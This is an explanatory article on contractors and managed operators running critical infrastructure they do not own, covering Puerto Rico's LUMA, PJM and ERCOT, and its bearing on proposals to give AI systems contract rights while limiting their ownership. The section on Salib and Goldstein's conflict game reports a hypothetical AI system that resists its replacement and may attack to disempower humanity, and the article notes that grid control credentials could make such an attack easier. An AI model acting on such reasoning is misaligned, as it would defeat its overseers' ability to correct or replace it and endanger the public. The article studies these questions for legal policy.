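# Operating critical infrastructure without owning it: AI systems as contractors and managed service providers

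## Owning infrastructure and running it

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that a country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks and telephone networks. The owner of such a system often does not run it. In Puerto Rico a public corporation, the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), owns the transmission and distribution lines, and a private company, LUMA Energy, has run them since June 2021. On 25 November 2026 the island's Supreme Court cancelled LUMA's contract by five votes to four. Nobody in charge proposed that PREPA run the lines itself again. The governor, Jenniffer González, said that she would seek another company, as Coto (2026) reported in *Puerto Rico's Supreme Court cancels a key power contract*, and the federal board that oversees the island's finances complained that no successor was in place. The court allowed one year for the change,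 but experts in Guillama Capella's *One year won't be enough* (2026) expect it to take longer.

PREPA holds title to the grid, meaning it legally owns the assets, while LUMA has operational control, the practical ability to decide minute by minute what the equipment does. This difference has begun to matter for AI policy because some legal scholars and lawmakers would let AI systems, or companies that AI systems run, make contracts and hold property, but would limit what they may own. An ownership limit bars a class of persons from holding title to certain assets or shares in them. An AI system that ran a grid on LUMA's terms would own no part of it, so it is unclear how much such a limit would restrain the system.

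Legal definitions of critical infrastructure give ownership little weight. In the United States, the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health and safety. The damage from a failure depends on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. It also depends on who holds the control credentials, which are the accounts, keys and permissions that let someone send commands to those computers.

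### The ladder of contracts

Owners can contract out a little of the work or nearly all of it. The water board of the Malaysian state of Sabah hired Halcrow Water Services and a local partner, Salcon Engineering, only to find and repair leaks in the city of Sandakan. The *Public–Private Partnership Handbook*, a guide for governments, reports that the contractors cut physical losses by almost 17.5 million litres a day, against a target of 15 million. The board remained the city's water supplier. Under broader contracts, a company may run the whole system for decades and pay for its expansion.

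| Contract | Who holds title | Who gives commands | Who pays for investment | Usual length | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | Public owner | Owner; the contractor does a defined task | Owner | One to a few years | Owner, by letting it lapse and inviting new bids |
| Management contract | Public owner | Contractor's managers, usually through the owner's staff | Owner | 2 to 5 years | Owner at expiry; renewal is unusual |
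| Operations-and-maintenance contract | Public owner | Contractor | Owner | 2 to 5 years, with longer terms now more common | Owner at expiry, or either side if the other defaults |
| Lease | Public owner | Operator | Owner; the operator pays for upkeep and some replacement | 8 to 15 years | Owner at expiry, though the parties often negotiate a further term |
| Concession | Usually the public owner | Concessionaire | Concessionaire | 25 to 30 years | Owner at expiry; an earlier exit usually means compensation |
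| Managed service | Customer | Provider, by remote access | Customer for its own equipment, provider for its tools | Varies; often a renewable subscription | Either side on notice; the customer must also withdraw the credentials |

The last column gives the usual way to end each contract. Most of these contracts also let one side terminate if the other defaults, and a court can strike a contract down. Managed services are a different industry from the rest. A managed service provider runs other organisations' computer systems or networks, and may have many customers at once.

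The categories in these rows overlap, according to the World Bank's *Contracts & Agreements*, which also warns that an agreement's name may not match its type. The World Bank's *Structuring Management, Operation and Maintenance Services* treats management and operations-and-maintenance contracts as one family, and adds that governments use longer versions in water and energy when a lease or concession would be too politically sensitive. Ownership can also change hands under a build–operate–transfer contract, which is related to a concession. The *Public–Private Partnership Handbook* describes the private developer as owning a new plant for a set period before the public body takes it over.

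Even so, the contractor takes daily control from the second row of the table onward, while the public owner generally keeps title through the last row. Title alone therefore doesn't show which of these contracts a waterworks operates under, or whether it has one.

Whether staff move to the operator also affects how easily an owner can take its system back. Under a management contract, employees usually stay with the owner. The World Bank notes that they often keep looking to the owner for instructions, which makes it hard for the contractor to enforce discipline. The bank regards this as a defect, but the owner benefits from still employing people who know the plant. Under a lease, employees tend to move to the operator, as the World Bank explains in *Leases and Affermage Contracts* (an affermage is a variant in which the operator keeps an agreed fee from customers' payments and passes a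 surcharge to the owner). The owner's right to end the contract is then less useful, because it no longer employs the people who know how to run the system.

Puerto Rico's own handover took about a year with the new operator already chosen: the parties signed in June 2020 and LUMA took over in June 2021. PREPA agreed to pay a fixed fee of $60 million for the preparation, plus hourly rates and expenses. The year the court has now allowed must also cover the search for a company.

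Ending the contract was slow as well. LUMA had been working under a supplementary agreement because the main fifteen-year term was to begin only after PREPA had restructured its debts, and a 2022 letter extended that arrangement. The government sued in December 2025. According to *Puerto Rico Supreme Court cancels LUMA Energy's contract* (Velez Gonzalez, 2026), the majority held that the letter changed the original terms so much that it needed the same approvals as the original deal, but it never received them. The judges also found that the letter exceeded the legal limit on the length of such partnerships and left some compliance to LUMA's discretion.

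Aviles (2020) told Congress that the island's arrangement was comparable to one on Long Island, New York, where the public power authority had hired a private firm, PSEG Long Island, to operate and maintain its grid.

### What an owner owns

These contracts are easier to understand using the economic account of ownership in Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). A contract can grant specific rights, such as the right to set a maintenance schedule, but it can't cover every event. Grossman and Hart call the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open the residual rights of control, and they define owning an asset as holding those rights.

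Suppose a contract specifies how often the operator must trim trees near the lines but not which of two damaged substations to repair first after a storm. In that case, the owner decides. Both sides know this in advance, so the owner has a stronger bargaining position when something unexpected happens and more reason to invest in the asset beforehand. The other party has less reason to invest, since it may have to share the gains in a later renegotiation. Grossman and Hart therefore argue that the best owner is the party whose investment matters more.

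Puerto Rico's contract reversed the default for operations. Under the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority's (PREPA's) *Puerto Rico Transmission and Distribution System Operation and Maintenance Agreement* (2020), some rights are reserved to PREPA and the government body that administers the contract. Outside those rights and any other express exceptions, the operator, LUMA, may exercise all of PREPA's rights in providing its services, and it has the "autonomy and responsibility" to operate the system and write the policies for doing so. LUMA also has the exclusive right to occupy and use the system for that work. PREPA may inspect during business hours on reasonable notice, but it must follow LUMA's security procedures and may be limited to read-only access, which lets it monitor the grid but not send commands.

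LUMA may use the lines only to serve PREPA and its customers, must hand over all the revenue it collects, and is bound by budgets and performance measures. But LUMA would decide the substation question if nothing in the agreement settled it. By Grossman and Hart's definition, the company therefore holds much of what ownership consists of for as long as the contract lasts, even though PREPA holds the title.

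The parties had a tax reason to keep ownership and operation separate. PREPA had financed the grid with bonds whose interest is exempt from federal income tax, and to protect that exemption they drafted the agreement so that LUMA would count only as a service provider. LUMA promised never to claim depreciation or other tax benefits of an owner. Because the agreement depends on the contractor not owning the grid, a contractor in this position does not object to lacking title.

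### Formal and real authority

The right to decide gives little control to someone who cannot judge the options. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens, which goes to whoever has the information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out what the available projects are worth. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes a project and she approves it, because their interests overlap enough that his choice is better for her than doing nothing. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

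If the superior understands a decision with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose a utility's owner understands 10% of the decisions about its network and approves any advice it cannot judge. The operator understands 95% of the decisions, including 95% of those the owner doesn't understand. The operator then in effect makes 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all decisions, although the owner has approved them. The owner in effect makes 10%, and neither side understands the remaining 4.5%.

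The operator's share of decisions falls slowly as the owner gains expertise. If the owner doubles the share of decisions it understands to 20%, the operator still decides 76%. The operator's share falls below half only when the owner understands more than about 47% of decisions. An owner with enough engineers to do that would be paying for a good part of a second operator, an expense most owners hire a contractor to avoid.

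The multiplication assumes that the owner's knowledge and the operator's are independent. This assumption matters little, since the operator's share is 85% if the owner understands only things the operator also understands, and 90% if the owner's knowledge covers the operator's gaps. The assumption that the owner approves what it cannot judge matters far more. If the owner refused instead, the operator would lose its influence, but 90% of decisions would go unmade, and a power grid needs somebody to balance supply and demand continuously. Approval is sensible in Aghion and Tirole's model because the two parties want broadly similar things. Where their aims diverge, it gives control of the decisions to an operator that will use it badly.

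The percentages also give every decision equal weight. An owner could keep the few that matter most, such as whether to build a new line, and leave the rest to the operator. That works better for investment decisions than for operating decisions, because even a routine switching command can black out a city. Courts and regulators would apply separate legal tests to decide whether the operator "controls" the utility.

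### Three ways an AI system can be the operator

An AI system could occupy LUMA's position in three ways, and a limit on what AI may own bears on each of them differently.

The most familiar arrangement is software inside a contractor that people own. The contractor signs the contract and answers for mistakes. The software advises the contractor's control-room staff, or holds control credentials and sends the commands itself. A limit on ownership by AI systems would not apply here, because the software owns nothing and is not a party to the contract. But the arrangement adds a layer to the chain of approval. If the invented owner still understands 10% of decisions, the contractor's staff understand 30%, the software handles 95%, and each layer approves what it cannot judge, then the owner decides 10%, the staff 27%, and the software just under 60% (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95).

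An AI system might instead manage a company whose shares all belong to people. The company, as the legal person, would bid for the work and sign the contracts, while the AI system would choose the bids, the subcontractors and the maintenance plan. A regulator who checked the share register would find no AI owners, and would have to ask who makes the company's decisions to discover the AI system's role.

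The remaining possibility is that the contract is held by an AI legal person, meaning an AI system that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Only in this case does an ownership limit apply to the operator directly, and even then it may have little effect. Under the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA) agreement, the operator, LUMA, takes no legal, equitable, tax, beneficial or leasehold interest in the grid, so an AI system barred from owning power lines could accept the same terms. The limit might even weaken the owner's position in one respect. PREPA insisted on a third-party guarantee before the agreement took effect, so that it would have someone to claim against if LUMA failed. An AI legal person with little property of its own would need a guarantor even more, and the guarantor would have to be someone the law allows to hold substantial assets.

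## Proposals to let AI systems make contracts but limit what they own

An AI system cannot sign an operations contract in its own name today. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law classes AI systems as objects, which people own, wherever it has ruled on the question. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that, for the sake of human safety, some capable future AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, as companies can.

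These proposals concern AI systems that are roughly as capable as a person, pursue goals at least partly different from those of the people around them, and can predict how those people will respond to their actions. Such a system would have some chance of winning a fight with humanity but would lose a great deal in it. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights, and a system that could defeat humanity without losing anything would have no reason to bargain.

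### The conflict game

Under present law, a company that owns an AI system may switch it off or retrain it at will, and often has good reason to. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that can plan would foresee the replacement and have reason to resist, and the authorities would then side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AI systems each choose either to ignore the other or to attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

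| | AI side attacks | AI side ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI side 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI side 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans score higher by attacking, whether the AI side ignores them (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks them (1,000 instead of 0). The AI side faces the same choice, so both attack and score 1,000, although each would have scored 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

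Threatening an AI system with punishment does not help, because a system that already expects deletion has little left to lose. A right not to be switched off helps only for some payoffs. Suppose humans could give the system 1,500 of the 5,000 they would get by dominating it. The system would prefer this to the 1,000 it gets from fighting, and humans would keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they get from peace. But if domination were worth 3,999, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to satisfy the system, leaving them with less than they get from peace. The system would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

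### Why trade could beat attack

Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who agrees to pay 3. After the sale each side has 3, compared with 1 each without a trade. Without courts, a buyer who took the goods and kept the money would get 5 and leave the seller with 0, so neither side would risk the deal. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

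A contract in which humans and AI systems promised never to attack each other could not be enforced, since a successful attack would leave no court to hear the claim. Courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Suppose each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000. An attack ends the game, but trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001.

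This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as equal to the same gain today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they ignore discounting, but write that including it would in general only mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is small. If each round is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/*d* in total, which reaches 5,000 only when *d* is 0.06% or less. With one trade a day, a system that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would do better to attack, however long the trading lasted. With one trade a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year. So the argument holds only if trade is frequent, or valuable compared with what an attack could seize.

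A contract to run a power grid is large, so each round of trade would be worth more, but the control credentials would also make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. If they raised the payoff of a lone attack from 5,000 to 6,000, trade would need 2,001 rounds to overtake it. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation lasts only while attacking people would harm the attacker enough or trading with them is worthwhile. Their argument therefore depends partly on what an AI system's contracts let it do.

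Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome after AI systems gain contract rights, because a side that expects an attack scores 1,000 by striking and 0 by waiting. Partly for this reason, the proposal is to grant the rights early, before any system is dangerous, which would signal that people intend to trade.

### Contract first, property in support

Contract rights are central to this argument, and property rights protect what an AI system earns through contracts. If anyone could seize those earnings, the system would gain nothing from a bargain. The right to sue over deliberate harm has a similar purpose, since an offer from someone who is free to destroy the system is closer to a threat.

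The argument therefore requires only that an AI system be able to keep money and the things it trades for, such as computing time. A law that stopped it from owning power lines would still allow nearly all of its possible bargains, including operations contracts.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that people have. They think rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy would make people less safe. They would also attach duties to the rights they do grant. An AI system could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight, or build up its power by investing in weapons or political influence. It might also have to log its use of computing power, cooperate with monitoring and share copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. They would base the penalty for a breach on how far it helped the system become ungovernable, because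 the breach may cause no immediate harm. Their shorter account, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), lists similar limits, including on buying weapons and running influence campaigns.

Neither list bars owning critical infrastructure, so such a bar would extend their proposal. The extension is natural, since a grid, like a weapon, gives whoever controls it a way to harm many people at once. But a ban on buying weapons works because people generally have to obtain a weapon before they can use it, whereas LUMA took over running Puerto Rico's grid without buying any of it.

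A broader condition in the article comes closer to addressing the problem. The law could recognise an AI system's contracts and property only as long as the system did not use its accumulated resources to increase its ability to harm people. If a regulator tried to apply this condition to a bid to run a waterworks, the bidder would answer that it gains control by doing the work and uses almost none of its resources to get it.

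They also suggest that the law could restrict contracts directly by barring an offending AI system from certain transactions, much as a crooked lawyer loses the licence to practise. A regulator could use this power to keep an offender from bidding to run a grid. Using it against the current operator is harder because, as in Puerto Rico, a successor has to be ready first.

### Argentina's companies without people in charge

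In May 2026 Argentina's government proposed something close to an AI legal person, in a bill it sent to Congress to replace the corporations law in force since 1972. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), such a company could sign contracts and hold assets on its own, and human shareholders would be optional. In early July the bill was before Congress and its passage was uncertain.

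Even the most autonomous format, which would keep its records on a blockchain, would still need people in three roles: a legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation, and a compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. Legal commentators add that a director who configures or supervises the AI system remains responsible for what it does.

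These requirements would not stop the company from taking an operations contract. A person might have to sign it, but no person would have to run the grid afterwards. The promoter's liability may not help the client much, since it covers obligations at formation and the company might sign the contract years later.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that company law exists partly to keep a clearly accountable human behind a company's decisions, and that the bill would remove that person. President Javier Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari answered that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

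Milei replied in an official statement of 18 June, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), published by Argentina's Office of the President. He argued that a legal person has its own net worth, so victims have something to claim against, and that this matters more if AI-run companies are riskier than others. He said these companies would face the same penalties as companies with human managers. He also saw a tension between Harari's worry that nobody can send an AI system to prison and his view that bankruptcy would be like death for it. Milei concluded that such a system would probably be more careful than a human executive.

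The argument about net worth is weaker for an operator than for an ordinary company. Because the public client owns the grid, the contractor may have few assets for a victim to claim, though human-run contractors have the same problem. Milei wrote that the Dutch East India Company's abuses came from powers the state had delegated to it, including military force and the right to make treaties, which an AI-run company would lack. But an operations contract is also a delegation by a public body, and an Argentine utility could give a non-human corporation powers as wide as LUMA's. Milei adds that the law could dissolve a company that misbehaved, but if that company ran the grid, someone else would have to take over running it.

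### The American bans

Several American states are moving the other way. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Claggett introduced in September 2025, would deny AI systems legal personhood and prevent the law from recognising them as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property".

The sentence only withholds a legal status and does not forbid a person to let software open a valve, although the word "controlling" looks as if it would reach an AI system in LUMA's position. The rest of the bill supports this reading. Assets that an AI system manages would legally belong to the person responsible for it, and anyone who deploys or operates a system that could affect public safety would have to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over it. Those provisions would be pointless if AI systems could not run anything. *H.B. 469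 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), by the legislature's own staff attorney, also describes the clause as barring the law from recognising an AI system as an owner, controller or title holder.

Under the bill, an AI system could not hold the contract itself, because it could not be a legal person. This rule goes further than a limit on ownership, since it applies even to a contract that gives the operator no property.

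A company that an AI system manages is a harder case. Under the bill, an AI system may not "serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company, and any appointment to such a role is void. If a person holds the title of manager and signs whatever the system recommends, the system arguably serves in a similar role, but there is no appointment for a court to void. The bill also doesn't address contracts the company has already signed, so a utility that discovered the arrangement would gain no new right to cancel.

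A contractor run by people could still legally use AI software. It would be liable for harm and would have to report serious incidents, and poor supervision might count as negligence. How much this achieves depends on what counts as "proper" oversight, which the bill does not define. If a control room's staff understood 30% of the software's decisions and approved the rest anyway, courts would have to decide whether that was proper oversight.

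Missouri's *HB 1746* would have much the same effect. The Missouri House of Representatives' official summary lists the same bans on managing companies and on owning, controlling or holding title to property, and a similar duty of oversight. Neither state seems close to a decision that would settle these readings. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that Ohio had no substantial AI regulation and was unlikely to pass any by the legislature's December deadline. Missouri's bill was still pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

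Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*). Idaho enacted its ban in 2022, North Dakota in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023) and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's governor signed that state's ban, Senate Bill 837, in 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

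Measures in Idaho and Utah prevent government entities from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*. They would presumably stop a public water board from hiring an AI system as its contractor. A ban on personhood alone does much less to restrict a company run by an AI system, because the company is already a legal person and can sign contracts itself.

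### Whether to ban AI personhood now

Supporters of the bans mostly cite accountability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, gave the example of a self-driving car whose maker blames the software for a crash. He wanted the law to rule this out in advance, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. He also wanted companies to answer for what chatbots tell children. Among other sponsors, Ohio's appealed to the belief that humans bear God's image, and North Dakota's wanted to protect the rights of human beings.

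For infrastructure, accountability is a strong reason to ban AI personhood. A utility needs a contractor it can sue and regulators can punish, and a ban ensures that a person or an ordinary company has signed the contract. Personhood could also let AI systems accumulate resources and concentrate power. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills, mentions this concern but takes no firm position on personhood.

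They do oppose a lasting ban. They argue that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one accident, and that a blanket rule might discourage later legislators from working out who should pay when a highly autonomous system does harm. They found bills in twelve states, many with nearly identical text, and little input from AI experts.

Tony Rost, who directs The Harder Problem, made a related criticism in The Regulatory Review, that none of the measures he examined has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. Washington's bill, which its sponsor introduced after voters in Everett gave a river legal rights, lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Rost concedes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. He would keep the bans but have them lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed them, or require a review if a body such as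 the National Academies found that the science had changed. That would preserve Maynard's protection against blame-shifting. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

Salib and Goldstein have a further reason to oppose a permanent ban. It would rule out the contracts that they think give a capable AI system a reason to keep the peace, and the fines and exclusions that they think could deter it. A renewable ban could allow these later, but their argument favours granting the rights before dangerous systems arrive. Alexander and colleagues worry about the law's consistency, arguing that judges will reach increasingly strained results if they must treat every future system as an object, however independently it acts. They also distinguish the personhood of a company, which the law creates for convenience,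 from the legal identity of a human being, which the law recognises and which carries basic rights. An AI contractor would need only the kind of personhood a company has, and much of the religious objection concerns human legal identity.

Another approach would avoid personhood by giving every AI system an owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would assign a system to its creator if the creator can be traced. Otherwise, the first person to gain decrypted access and take custody of the system would own it, and the government could pay a bounty if the system was not worth capturing otherwise. The rule seems reasonable for Fagan's examples, which include an automated newsletter and a tax-filing service. It would be dangerous for software that runs a waterworks, because whoever captured the software first might also get the credentials for the pumps.

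## Grid operators in the United States that own no power lines

LUMA runs one owner's lines under one contract, but in much of the United States, independent system operators (ISOs) each direct the high-voltage lines of many owners and own none themselves. An ISO balances electricity supply and demand, monitors the lines for overloads and runs the wholesale market where power stations sell electricity. PJM Interconnection does this for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) handles about 90% of the electricity Texas uses.

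### Moving operation away from owners

For most of the twentieth century, the same utility usually owned both the power stations and the lines that carried their electricity. Rival generators needed those lines to reach customers, and the utility had good reason to make that difficult. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, issued Order No. 888, *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities*. It required every utility that owned, controlled or operated interstate lines to let others use them on published, equal terms.

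FERC also encouraged utilities, but did not require them, to hand control of their lines to independent operators, and it set out 11 principles for such operators, according to FindLaw's *FERC Proposals and Orders on Standard Market Design and Regional Transmission Organizations*. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *FERC Investigates ISOs* (1996) reported that participants at a conference that January had agreed that an operator must be independent, but not on how to ensure it.

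Rules requiring equal terms were not enough while utilities still ran the lines themselves, so FERC's Order No. 2000, of December 1999, promoted regional transmission organisations, which are ISOs that meet further federal conditions. FERC explained in a follow-up order, *Regional Transmission Organizations* (2000), that it wanted every owner of transmission lines in the country to place them under the control of such a body. FERC (2000) required each organisation to be independent, cover a suitable region, have operational authority and maintain short-term reliability. The National Regulatory Research Institute, a research body for state regulators, pointed out that joining was voluntary. Utilities in most of the Southeast still run their own lines.

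FERC wanted to stop utilities from favouring their own power stations. It concluded that this depended on who ran the lines, so its remedy did not change who owned them.

Texas needed its own law because its main grid lies within one state and largely outside FERC's authority over interstate transmission. Utilities founded ERCOT in 1970 to coordinate their connected systems, but each kept running its own area. According to the Supreme Court of Texas in *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas* (2023), the legislature broke up the combined utilities in 1999 and required an operator "sufficiently independent" of any producer or seller of electricity. ERCOT has been that operator since 2001.

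EU law allows a similar arrangement. If a company that produced or sold electricity also owned a transmission network in September 2009, the member state may appoint an independent system operator instead of making the company give up the network. The owner must then finance the investments that the operator chooses and the national regulator approves, or agree to let someone else finance them.

### What a utility hands over to PJM

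In 1997, a group of line owners agreed to give PJM responsibility for regional planning and operations (FERC, 2024). The owners later merged their separate agreements into PJM's *Consolidated Transmission Owners Agreement* (2005). The version that took effect in 2013 divides the work as follows.

| Matter | PJM's part | The utility's part |
|---|---|---|
| Running the lines | Directs the operation of all lines on its list | Physically operates and maintains every line it owns |
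| Planned outages | May approve, refuse or reschedule them | Proposes them and does the work |
| How much power a line can carry | Reviews the figure and may change it; its figure applies during a dispute | Calculates the figure and supplies the data |
| New lines | Draws up the regional plan | Builds or finances what the plan assigns to it, if it can get permits and recover the cost |
| Money | Collects the charges and pays the utilities | Applies to FERC to set its own revenue and rates |
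| Sale or retirement of lines | Cannot use the agreement to object to a sale | Decides |

Under this agreement, an engineer at PJM may decide that a line must come out of service, but an employee of the utility opens the switch. The utility therefore keeps the control credentials for its equipment, whereas in Puerto Rico the contractor has them.

The utility also keeps every right that it did not expressly transfer, which is the reverse of LUMA's contract. Because PJM's utilities hold these residual rights, they are still full owners of their lines by Grossman and Hart's definition, but PJM decides from minute to minute how power flows over those lines. An operator can therefore have operational control with only a few specific rights, as long as one of them is the right to give orders.

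A utility may leave its grid operator on 90 days' notice, but its departure takes effect only once it meets the reliability standards for running its own area or joining another, arranges comparable access for other users of its lines, and gets FERC's approval. Leaving should still be easier for the utility than it is for PREPA, because the utility employs the people who operate the switches.

### Who must obey, and who may refuse

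National reliability standards also oblige utilities to follow an operator's instructions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, writes these standards, and FERC approves them. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved a revised set on grid operations. Under NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3*, power-plant operators and local distributors had to comply with every instruction from their transmission operator unless compliance was physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A later version, NERC's *TOP-001-6*, contains the same exceptions.

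A companion standard creates the same duty towards the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across a wide area. Anyone who cannot carry out an instruction must tell the coordinator, and NERC puts a breach of either duty in its most severe category. A utility cannot refuse an instruction simply because it thinks the instruction is unwise.

PJM's agreement gives utilities more room to refuse instructions in an emergency than the national standard does. A utility must follow PJM's instructions, but it may decline any action if it "deems" refusal necessary to prevent injury, death or damage to property. Under the national standard, it may refuse on safety grounds only if the instruction conflicts with an actual safety requirement. Read literally, PJM's clause might let a utility refuse to black out a town in freezing weather, because the cut would endanger residents. If many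 utilities did this at once, the whole grid could fail and endanger far more people.

NERC registers companies by the jobs they do, with separate categories for the owners and the operators of power lines and of power stations, and a company can be in several. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), ERCOT balances supply and demand, coordinates reliability and plans for its region. It also shares the transmission operator's duties with local utilities, though it owns no lines or power stations. A company's categories determine its duties. After the 2021 storm, FERC and NERC recommended that owners of power stations adapt them to extreme cold, and that owners and operators train staff in winter procedures every year.

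Operators have duties of their own, so a regulator can discipline a company that owns no power lines. On the mainland, an AI-run contractor that took over a utility's transmission control room would ordinarily have to register as the operator.

PER-003, one of the FERC-reviewed standards on staff training and qualifications, requires grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. Applicants earn it by passing an exam and keep it through continuing training. The certificate goes to an individual, so a contractor that relied on an AI system would still need certified people at the desk. But the standard does not limit how much those people may rely on software, and AI tools already do part of the work in some control rooms.

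### Texas in February 2021

The most drastic order a grid operator can give is to cut off customers' power. ERCOT gave this order repeatedly during a winter storm in February 2021. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts (MW) on the evening of 14 February. Power stations then failed one after another overnight, mostly because equipment froze, and ERCOT could import no more than 1,220 MW from neighbouring grids.

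American power grids run at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Many power stations have relays that disconnect them if the frequency stays too low. In Texas, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected after nine minutes below 59.4 hertz, which could have blacked out the entire grid.

| Time, 15 February | New cut ordered | Total cut ordered | Frequency |
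|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.944 hertz |
| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 59.820 hertz |
| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 59.496 hertz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW | 59.306 hertz |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW | Rising; above 60 by 2:02 |

On February 15, 2021, the frequency of the Texas grid stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, power stations could have started disconnecting automatically. Power stations kept failing, and by that evening ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, more than a quarter of the previous day's record winter demand. The cuts lasted nearly three days.

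More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC estimate that at least 210 people died. Most of the deaths were connected to the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. NTD's *Texas Supreme Court Rules ERCOT is Immune From Lawsuits* (2023) reports at least 246 deaths. The storm also brought down power lines, so ERCOT's orders did not cause all of the outages.

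FERC and NERC concluded that ERCOT was right to order the power cuts. They blamed the crisis mainly on frozen equipment and fuel shortages at power stations, which ERCOT did not own. But ERCOT decided, within minutes, how much of the state's demand would go unmet.

Local utilities, rather than ERCOT, chose which circuits to switch off, and this division of work made the shortage worse. Most of the gas producers and processors that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of customers to protect, so some cuts stopped gas production and deprived power stations of fuel. ERCOT had not foreseen this because it does not carry out the cuts. FERC and NERC could not determine how many gas sites lost power this way.

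### ERCOT's immunity from lawsuits

Two lawsuits against ERCOT reached the Texas Supreme Court together. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, sued over the storm. The state's Public Utility Commission had told ERCOT to set the wholesale price at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and ERCOT kept it there for 32 hours after withdrawing its orders to cut power. CPS alleged that this overcharged buyers by $16 billion. Panda Power, a group of private-equity investors, sued over older forecasts. It said it had built three power stations because ERCOT predicted shortages, and that ERCOT later predicted a surplus instead.

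In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects a state from lawsuits to which it has not consented. The ruling will probably also free ERCOT from thousands of Texans' claims over deaths, injuries and damage in the 2021 winter storm, according to The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can't be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023).

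The majority relied heavily on the state's control over ERCOT. The commission has "complete authority" over ERCOT's finances, budget and operations, and can fine it or withdraw its certification. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state's House appoint the committee that picks eight of ERCOT's board members. The court had earlier refused immunity to a private university's police department, partly because the state neither set the department's policies nor hired its officers.

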